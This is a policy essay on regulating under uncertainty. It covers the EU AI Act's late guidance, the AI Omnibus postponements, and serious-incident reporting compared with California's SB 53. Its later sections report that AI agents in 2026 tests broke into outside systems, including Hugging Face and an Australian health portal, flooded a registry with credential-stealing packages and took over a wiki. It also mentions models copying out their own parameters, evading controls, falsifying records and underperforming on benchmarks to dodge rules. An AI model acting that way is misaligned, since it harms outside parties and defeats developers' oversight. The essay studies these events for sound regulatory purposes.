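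Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that general rules for generative AI can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell prefers rules for particular uses, with compensation and insurance for the harm that does occur. This suits harms that money can repair and the company can afford, but it offers little protection against an irreversible accident. Unless companies are liable regardless of fault, courts would also still have to decide how much care was enough, so companies would face the same uncertainty under accident law.

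Leicht, too, thinks that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. But he makes an exception for reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations, because they make sense whatever form the technology takes. The duty to report serious incidents belongs in that group. It covers what has happened, not what future models will be able to do, so technical change is a poor reason to leave it undefined. Technical change is a better reason to leave a term such as "adequate" security undefined, since its meaning depends on what attackers and models can do.

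He is more doubtful about rules that take effect only once AI passes some test. If an expert panel decides when the condition has been met, companies cannot predict its decision. If the condition is tied to a specific benchmark, developers can train for it or make a model underperform to stay below the trigger.

### A provisional answer with a review date

An authority that isn't ready to settle on a permanent definition can publish a provisional one, promise not to penalize companies that follow it, and set a date for reviewing it. In the worked example, a company that faces a possible requirement of 4 to 16 units of care and a penalty of 15 takes no care. If the regulator accepts 10 units for the next two years, the company takes 10. If the final requirement is 14, the public will have had 4 units too little for two years, which is still much better than no care.

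With a penalty of 30, the same company would have taken 16 units of care while the question was open, and the provisional answer would lower that to 10. So the method suits duties that companies have a reason to neglect, such as disclosing problems that nobody outside would notice. An authority that expects companies to be cautious anyway needs it less, and may prefer to let them stay cautious while it learns more.

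Regulators have used stopgap rules for decades. The EU's biocides regulation contained interim criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, which applied until the Commission adopted its own, so companies had rules to follow during the years of delay. American interim final rules work similarly, and China's regulator called its 2023 rules on generative AI "interim measures".

The weak point of a provisional answer is its scheduled review. The US Food and Drug Administration drafted a policy on medical software in 1989, never completed it, and withdrew it in 2005, after the software had changed beyond what the draft could cover. American agencies miss deadlines from Congress by more than a year on average, so they would probably miss many review dates too. If a provisional answer expires on its review date, a late review reopens the question. If the answer stays in force until the authority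 replaces it, companies remain protected, but the authority is under less pressure to review it. Lawmakers could add a hammer provision, under which, for instance, a stricter published draft takes effect if the review is late. Companies would then know the fallback, and those hoping for a lenient answer would gain nothing by delaying the review.

Even a punctual review gives companies a reason to postpone expensive work, since the rule may change. A regulator can reduce that incentive by promising a transition period for companies that built their systems around the provisional rule. Such a promise does little harm when the rule covers a reporting form, but for data centre security it could mean accepting weaker protection for years after the regulator has learned that stronger protection is needed.

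## The EU AI Act's missing guidance and moving dates

The AI Act's drafters planned to settle most of its open questions before companies had to comply. They set deadlines for supporting work by the Commission, the European standards bodies and the member states, and scheduled companies' duties to start later. For example, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due six months before the high-risk rules were to apply.

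The table compares the plan with what happened. The original dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Implementation* (2024), which counts them from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. The new dates come from the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Promised | Due | Arrived | Start of the matching duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
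| Guidelines on general-purpose models | No date in the Act | 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Naming of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Incomplete in July 2026 | High-risk rules, as below |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | Stand-alone systems: 2 August 2026, now 2 December 2027 |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one on 14 October 2026 | As above; AI in products: 2 August 2027, now 2 August 2028 |

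### How late the guidance was

Providers of general-purpose models fared best. Weeks before these providers' duties began, Marcelin and Killmayer (2025), in *AI Act implementation timeline*, were still telling members of the European Parliament to expect guidelines, standards and codes. The Code of Practice came out ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties began, and the guidelines came out 15 days before, which left very little time to change how a company documents a model. But providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, and the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year.

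The high-risk guidelines were much later. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty* reported that the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline and that officials were still working through feedback on the text. The Commission published the draft in May and extended the consultation on it from 23 June to 23 July, ten days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. If the Commission keeps to that date, companies will have eleven months to apply the guidelines, almost twice what the Act's drafters intended.

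The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for high-risk standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research reports that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in late July 2026. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems compliant. The presumption of compliance took effect only on 14 October, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

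The other standards are further behind. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still out for public comment, and gave September as the expected date for those on bias and data quality to reach that stage. The first standard took about three months to get from adoption to citation. If the others take as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt them by early September 2027 for them to be cited by 2 December 2027, which would leave companies no time after citation to put them into practice.

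The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2025 as the deadline for member states to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems. Almost a year later, EU lawmakers cited delays in setting up these authorities as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but didn't say how many countries were behind.

The Commission also finished its guidelines on transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, on 20 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Most of those duties began 13 days later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*, reported that the Commission planned to issue its guidance on how the Act fits with data protection, copyright and product safety law only around the third quarter of 2026.

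### How the AI Omnibus moved the dates

The AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would have started the high-risk rules only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply and AI in products twelve, with the rules applying no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that this left companies without a fixed start date, since the Commission could also start the rules early. If it had declared the tools ready on 1 January 2027, for example, the stand-alone rules would have applied from 1 July.

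Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected this mechanism and fixed the dates instead. The Commission's version would have largely protected companies from having to comply without standards, but they would have learned the start date only six or twelve months ahead. It would also have rewarded slow work on the standards, which industry experts help to write. With fixed dates, companies know when the rules start but may not have the standards by then.

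The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it in June, the regulation is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone rules would have applied. EU regulations normally enter into force twenty days after publication, but lawmakers shortened this to three days, citing legal certainty. Under the normal timing, the postponement would have taken effect on 13 August, after the stand-alone rules had applied for eleven days.

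The Omnibus kept the existing dates for the duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office's power to enforce them, and the transparency duties for new systems. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

One small change shows how unpredictable the negotiations were. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the Commission and the Council wanted to delay this duty until 2 February 2027, and Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. The final date is 2 December 2026, which none of them had proposed.

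The Omnibus also set new deadlines for the Commission. It must publish guidelines for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027 and specify by 2 August where existing product law makes parts of the high-risk rules unnecessary. The original Act required a binding template, due by early 2026, for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Omnibus replaced it with a voluntary one due by 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone rules start. The Commission is further ahead on the template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, a duty that begins on 2 December 2027. Uuk reported in November 2026 that a draft was open for comment until mid-January.

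### What a company could not know

Between 19 November 2025 and 27 July 2026, the law required a company selling software for ranking job applicants to comply by 2 August 2026, while the Commission was asking lawmakers to change that date. Such a company could not be sure that lawmakers would agree, or finish in time.

A provider that ignored the politics and prepared for August still had no harmonised standard to follow. Depending on the country, it might not have known which authority would check its work. Until the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May, it also had no official guidance on the exemption for systems that do only minor tasks within a high-risk area. Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expected, and that the rules for products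 could cover more systems than businesses had assumed.

The content of some rules was also open to change. The Commission had proposed that providers who concluded they were exempt should no longer have to register their systems in an EU database. Lawmakers kept the duty but simplified it, according to the law firm Cooley. They also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk, because the old one did "not provide the necessary clarity". A company that stopped work on a doubtful case may therefore have been waiting for a more lenient rule as well as a clearer one.

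Doubt about the date changed over the eight months. Suppose that preparing for August would cost the company 20 more than preparing later, because it would have to redo some of the work, and that missing a real deadline would cost it 50 in fines and lost sales. It should prepare if it thinks the chance of a postponement is below 60%, because at 60% the expected loss from waiting is 40% of 50, which equals the 20 it would save. In November 2025 a sensible company could have decided either way. After 7 May, only a failure to finish the formalities could have kept the August date, so most companies had good reason to wait.

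William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* noted that the Commission gave companies the detailed guidance they had asked for in the same month that negotiators agreed to move the deadlines. Companies therefore learned more about what the rules required when they had less reason to act on it.

### What companies did in the meantime

A postponement can only lead companies to stop preparing if they have already started. Suppose 40 of 100 surveyed companies were preparing for the high-risk rules in October 2025 and 30 of 100 were preparing in June 2026. Perhaps 10 had stopped and 60 had never begun. But if 10 of the 30 had started since October, then 20 had stopped and 50 had never begun. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by surveying the same companies both times.

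Companies that stopped were responding to news about the date, so a firm date might get them to resume. Those that never began may not have known that the rules covered them, or may have expected no inspections, so moving the date probably changed little for them.

Figures from firms that sell compliance software or advice are poor evidence on either group, because these firms profit from alarm about unprepared businesses and the companies they can easily reach are often customers who have already started preparing. A useful survey would include details of who was asked, how they were chosen and exactly what counted as preparation, since one company may mean a single meeting and another a complete risk-management system.

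Other evidence of what companies did is indirect. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) studied free tools that tell a business which of the Act's duties apply to it. They started with 45 in September 2025 and selected 12. One of the 12 received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, the month of the political deal. So people were still interested in the rules, although some visitors were probably students or consultants, and one month's figure can't show whether interest had fallen.

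The researchers ran six invented cases, including a CV-screening system and a spam filter, through eight of the tools and collected 48 reports. The reports were often hedged, and their advice tended to repeat the law instead of specifying who should do what. Most tools covered risk classification, but fewer covered data governance or cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues warn that the tools could give users a false sense of compliance.

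Missing guidance explains only some of the tools' flaws. A tool cannot give a definite answer about a disputed category, but the Act's text has included data governance duties since 2024, so leaving them out is the toolmaker's mistake. A small company that relied on a tool that omitted them might sincerely report in a survey that it was ready.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, show what a willing developer could do without standards. They used a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess a rebuilt version of software that recognises emotions from faces, originally built for an interactive film installation. The first version lacked the data needed to check whether it worked equally well for people of different races and ages. After they changed the data and the model, the software was more accurate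 and met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of the catalogue's six areas that they examined.

The researchers concluded that the catalogue was valuable preparation but could not establish legal compliance, because the harmonised standards were not fully available. They improved a single system and had no product to sell, so their work doesn't show how many companies would make the same effort. It does show that a company could have used the eight months to improve its system, even though it could not have obtained the legal presumption of compliance.

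### The argument over the postponement

The Commission and industry groups argued that it is unfair to hold companies to a duty before they have the tools to meet it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the Act describes results, such as adequate accuracy, without saying how to prove them. A company that follows a cited standard can point to a method that others have already checked. Without a standard, each company has to invent its own proof, and each assessor has to judge it from scratch.

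In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli replied that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The law does need a working enforcement structure in each member state, so on this view the late national authorities were a better reason for delay than the late standards.

Caroli's reply is strong for most stand-alone systems, such as the CV-ranking software, because the Act lets providers assess these systems themselves. It is weaker for biometric systems, including the emotion recogniser. If no harmonised standard exists, their providers must use a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. Few such bodies are qualified to assess AI, so the duty was nearly impossible to meet for companies that depend on one. Lawmakers could have postponed the rules for those companies alone, but they moved the date for everyone.

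The Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications when the standards bodies miss a deadline. These substitute for harmonised standards and give the same presumption of compliance, so they could have served as a provisional answer of the kind regulators have used elsewhere. But the European Parliament and Council listed common specifications among the things that were late.

Critics object that the postponement helped companies that had waited. Suppose two companies each face preparation costs of 100. One pays in August 2026 and has to redo a fifth of the work when the final standards arrive in December 2027. The other pays everything in December 2027. At an annual discount rate of 10%, their costs in August 2026 money are about 118 and 88. The first company gets a better system sixteen months earlier, but it spends about 30 more.

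Companies may also expect the date to move again. With the earlier figures, a company should still prepare even if its estimate of that chance rises from 10% to 40%. But if missing the deadline would cost it only 30, perhaps because it expects few inspections, it should wait once that chance exceeds one in three. Doubt about the new date therefore does the most damage where enforcement is already weak.

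The postponement also gives companies more time to launch systems that can avoid the rules. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules start, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company that launches CV-ranking software in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years, and would have a reason not to improve the software. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

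The business technology site Verdict warned that the delay could put speed to market ahead of people's rights. The Good Lobby, a civil society group, said that a delay "is not a solution" and that the Omnibus might have made the rules more complicated.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees that a delay is no solution but thinks the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), she argues that the Act's problems lie in its design, which a later date can't fix. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits a hospital may be almost meaningless for a school. Too few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. A start-up that didn't know which assessment it needed in 2026 may still not know in 2027. She also thinks uncertainty favours companies with "enough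 lawyers, money and time to navigate it".

Raposo is right that the extra time helps only to the extent that questions are answered during it. Even finished standards may settle less than companies hope. Bisconti and Galisai point out that general standards can't set an acceptable error rate for every sector, because a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want additional standards for each sector, which nobody can write until the general ones are stable.

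But she understates what the Omnibus changed. It clarified what counts as a safety component, moved most AI in machinery to a separate law and let the same notified body check a product under both the AI Act and existing product law. Her objection to the compute threshold for systemic-risk models is also weak. She says only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether they exceed it, but few other companies train models anywhere near it. Carey (2025) makes a better objection in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models.

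### Looking for a comparison group

The high-risk rules have never applied, so companies cannot yet have complied with them too little or too much. The moving dates can provide evidence about how companies prepare, but preparation is only a rough guide to later conduct. A company that stopped preparing in May 2026 may still be fully compliant by December 2027.

In the recitals of the regulation that changed the date, lawmakers say that delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up authorities made the original date unworkable. So unanswered questions about how to comply helped to make the date uncertain too. But the recitals are the official justification for a measure that politicians also promoted as a boost to European competitiveness, and they can't show whether lawmakers would have kept the date if the standards had been ready.

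General-purpose models' duties started on time, with guidance only weeks old. Any difference in conduct between their developers and companies with high-risk systems could come from who is regulated and who supervises them, rather than from the timing of the rules and guidance. A few large developers answer to a single Commission office for their models, whereas thousands of companies of every size will answer to national authorities for high-risk systems.

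Comparing stand-alone systems with AI in products would be a better test. On 7 May 2026, providers of stand-alone systems had less than three months until their deadline, while product makers had almost fifteen. If doubt about the date stopped companies from preparing, preparation should have fallen more among providers of stand-alone systems. To check this, researchers would need to have asked both groups the same questions before November 2025 and again in mid-2026. They would also have to account for product makers' longer experience with safety law.

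Researchers can use the marking duty to study how a later date affects conduct without running a survey. A provider that launched an image generator in August 2026 had to mark its output immediately, while one that launched in July had until 2 December under the same rule and guidelines. Researchers can generate images with each tool and check for marks. The comparison would not show how doubt about the date affects conduct, because the Omnibus ended that doubt in July. Some providers may also have hurried a release into July to gain four months, so researchers would first have to check whether launches bunched just before the August cutoff.

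## What developers report when the duty is unclear

Nobody has yet had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules, but developers of systemic-risk models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. During 2026, AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, repeatedly got into computer systems outside the companies running the agents. Each time, the developer had to decide whether to tell the AI Office.

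### A definition written for systems

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Under the Act's definition, an event or failure involving an AI system is a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
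- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) trace the mismatch to the Act's history. Lawmakers added rules for models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition that those rules rely on.

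Reading "model" in place of "system" doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent breaks into a software company's servers and copies files containing no personal data. Nobody is hurt, no critical infrastructure fails and no fundamental right is at stake. The only reportable harm that could apply is harm to property, and Bastians and Herbosch think that property, at least in the rules for systems, means physical objects. On that reading, the provider would have nothing to report, however large the intrusion.

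The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems fits that reading. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the factors it lists include the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage, which suit a wrecked machine better than a copied file. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) suggested that companies with both duties could still use the draft as a reference point, although it leaves out the duty on models. A developer that did so would learn much less about intrusions than about causation, which the Commission views broadly. For example, a wrong AI analysis of a medical case would count even if the patient came to harm only after a doctor acted on it.

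The Commission's guidelines on models add "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the list. They describe these as breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, which could be read to cover only attacks on the model, such as theft of its parameters. Bastians and Herbosch think attacks by a model count too, because the Commission's examples include a model copying out its own parameters. The Code of Practice supports their reading, since providers that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, even indirectly.

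The threshold for a "serious" breach is still undecided. Bastians and Herbosch suggest looking at how many agents took part and whether they evaded the developer's controls or falsified records of what they did.

The broad reading of the duty in the guidelines and the Code makes sense, because the duty exists so that the AI Office learns of dangers it cannot see for itself, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets laws in light of their purpose. But neither binds the court. The wording of the Act would support a provider that rejected the Commission's reading.

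### Models that never reach the market

The Act mostly applies to models on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The developer could say it was only running a laboratory test, even though the company whose servers the model entered experienced a real attack.

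The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not plan to release.

Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, took the opposite view, pointing out that GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, was released and available in Europe.

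The dates complicate this argument, because OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch regard the date as a technicality, partly because some legal scholars think the Act's duties apply from the start of development if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch also argue that once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to report on every model that played a significant part, including the internal one.

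Küsters's conclusion is weak for this case because it does not take Sol into account. It would be much stronger for an incident that involved only models the developer never planned to sell. Such incidents are a real possibility, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

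### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office even though it could have argued that the duty did not apply. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both developers had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. In Anthropic's incident, which also happened during tests, its model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", but the AI Office had evidently been told earlier.

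OpenAI handled an earlier case differently. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent researchers disclosed the incident on 11 September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. A week after the disclosure, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

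In June, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal. Bastians and Herbosch wrote in October that the company had not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a fourth incident. In the spring, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki that they had permission to read but not to edit, and posted about 18,000 messages there. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed a report about the wiki incident. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not specify which incident it covered. He may have meant the Hugging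 Face incident.

| Incident in 2026 | What OpenAI's agents did | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Took over a dormant site to exchange messages | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a software registry, in some cases with packages that tried to steal credentials | None by 18 September |
| Australian health portal, June | Breached a government website | OpenAI has not said |
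| Hugging Face, July | Broke into a company's infrastructure | Yes |

### Explaining the silence

Bastians and Herbosch suggest that OpenAI's silence on RubyGems may be due at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. Euractiv made a similar inference. The Hugging Face breach appears to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, so the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The laboratory evidence suggests that people tend to read vague rules in their own favour. But OpenAI's reading could also be correct. If the settled definition excluded incidents like RubyGems, the company would have complied by staying silent.

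Doubt about a duty and a modest chance of detection can together lead a company not to report an incident. Suppose that reporting costs the company 5 in staff time and unwelcome scrutiny, and that wrongly failing to report costs it 40 if the AI Office finds out. If the duty clearly applies and the chance of detection is 25%, silence has an expected cost of 10, so the company reports. If the company believes there is only a 40% chance that the duty covers the incident, the expected cost of silence falls to 4, and it does not report.

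If the victim has already noticed the intrusion, the AI Office is certain to hear of it. The expected loss from staying silent then rises to 16, and the company reports even though it is as unsure of the duty as before.

OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whereas outsiders took about four months to expose what had happened at RubyGems. Under a vague duty, companies may therefore report incidents that are about to become public anyway and leave out those that only they know about, the incidents the AI Office most needs to learn of. Clarity would not always help, however. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss from silence would be 4 even under a perfectly clear duty.

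Weak enforcement could also explain the silence, since the Commission could not fine model providers before 2 August 2026. But OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission had that power, and had still not filed a report on RubyGems in mid-September, six weeks after the power took effect. Neither point rules out this explanation, because in July the power was only weeks away, and by September a formal report might have added little to what the AI Office had already learned from the researchers.

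A provider might also think that an incident concerns the AI Office only if it affects the EU. This would easily explain silence about the Australian portal. Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris, while RubyGems serves programmers worldwide and has no particular link to Europe. How well this explanation fits the known cases depends on the German wiki. If The Next Web is right that OpenAI reported that incident, the EU link explains the cases about as well as legal doubt does. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI failed to report an incident with one of the clearest European connections, and the explanation is much weaker.

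Developers may avoid reporting an incident to protect their reputation or reduce the risk of lawsuits, however the rules define a reportable incident. In late September, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) described a suit, which OpenAI called meritless, over the Hugging Face breach. The Commission tells providers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but a company's lawyers may still worry about a written account of what went wrong. A vague definition makes it easier for a company that already prefers not to report to justify that decision.

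OpenAI may also have been unaware of some incidents. Its monitoring failed to detect the agents' activity before the Hugging Face breach, according to Küsters, and outside researchers found the wiki takeover. Being unaware could explain OpenAI's silence in the months before researchers exposed the RubyGems incident, but not in the week after. It also poorly explains the silence about the wiki takeover, because Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before saying anything.

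Legal doubt is consistent with everything OpenAI did, but so are some combinations of the other explanations, and four incidents at one company cannot show which explanation or combination is right. The AI Office could provide a clearer test by announcing that incidents like RubyGems count. If OpenAI and others then quickly reported similar past incidents, doubt would look like a large part of the reason for their silence, and if they did not, one of the other explanations would be more likely.

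Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to settle the definition in amended guidelines and to say whether near misses count when they show that a model has become more dangerous. They also suggest rewarding companies for reporting. In aviation, people who report a problem are protected from sanctions, and the AI Office could adopt a softer version of this by promising to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

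In the calculation above, a promise that cut the cost of reporting from 5 to 3 would be enough to persuade the company to report, even though it still thought the duty was 40% likely to apply. Such a promise would also be easier to introduce than a change to the Act. But a company with a very damaging secret may care little about the AI Office's goodwill.

### Which developers have the duty

The reporting duty applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, so it depends on the threshold of 10^25 operations as well as on the definition. The leading developers probably have little doubt about whether their largest models are covered. A developer whose model used 9 × 10^24 operations has no duty to report an intrusion, however capable the model is, unless the Commission has designated it. Designation can happen after the model has already caused trouble. The threshold is clear, but outsiders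 usually don't know how much compute went into a model, so when a developer reports nothing, they can't tell whether it had a duty to report.

The provider is harder to identify when one company modifies another's model. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from Hugging Face, includes an interactive tool to help developers work out whether they qualify as providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. A company that can't find the original figure can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about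 3.3 × 10^24.

Very few companies spend that much compute on changing a model, so the original developer usually remains the provider. This is convenient for documentation duties but works poorly for incident reports. Removing the safeguards from a freely downloadable model takes a tiny fraction of that compute. If the altered model then breaks into a hospital's records, the person who altered it would probably not count as a provider under the compute test, and the original developer may never hear about it.

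Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, companies that build on other companies' models. The channel could bring in some reports that the original developers cannot make.

### Signing the Code, or refusing to

A developer can reduce its doubt about when to report by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, whereas the Act requires only that they report "without undue delay". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the reporting commitments.

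Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The second complaint is about the Code's content, and Meta might have made it even if the Code had been perfectly clear.

Refusing to sign the Code did not make Meta's duties clearer. Meta must still report serious incidents, and it has to work out for itself what counts as one and how soon to report it. The Commission also warned in its guidelines that providers outside the Code might receive more requests for information. Refusing did leave Meta free to read the Act literally, without having agreed to a broader duty to report cybersecurity breaches. Meta may have wanted that freedom, or it may have distrusted a document that the Commission could later interpret strictly. Its refusal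 is weak evidence that uncertainty lowers compliance, because a company can stay outside the Code and still fulfil every duty in the Act.

Signing the Code also left some of OpenAI's reporting duties unclear. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face fits the Code's wording on cybersecurity breaches fairly well, and the RubyGems incident may fit too if the researchers are right about the stolen credentials. The wiki takeover does not, because nobody has shown that it did measurable harm. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices, found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. On 16 September 2026, eleven days after confirming the wiki takeover, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

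Bastians and Herbosch welcome the offer to share information voluntarily but warn that competition could lead a company to reconsider. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide what, when and how to report.

### California's clearer rule

In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's future depends partly on federal challenges to state AI laws.

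The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model each count if they cause death or bodily injury. A catastrophic harm counts if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

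| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations |
| Intrusion that injures nobody | Counts if "serious", in the Commission's non-binding view | Counts only in extreme cases |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered above the threshold |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI reported it | Officials said it did not have to be reported |

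GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California's officials could say what their law required and concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The vague European duty had prompted a report of the same breach. California's rule is also much narrower, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vagueness, but it does show that a clear definition can bring in fewer reports than a vague one if lawmakers set the bar too high. If a regulator settled the European definition by adopting the literal reading, it would remove the doubt but lose reports like this one.

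The Governor of California has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the one at Hugging Face. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI proposes replacing most of the harm thresholds with a list of events that a developer can observe. The list includes an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model getting around its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to the parameters of an unreleased model. Developers would report these events even if no one was harmed, and would not have to judge whether an event had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, which the Institute thinks no developer can do with confidence.

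The Institute also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's models, whether released, internal or still in training. Outsiders can't tell whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach exceeded 10^26 operations, and more efficient training will let smaller models match today's most capable ones. The state could add new kinds of incident by regulation, without passing another law.

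This approach removes much of the uncertainty in the European definition, and a tighter rule like this would make deliberate silence harder to excuse. Developers would still have to judge whether a model that ignored an instruction had "circumvented" a control.

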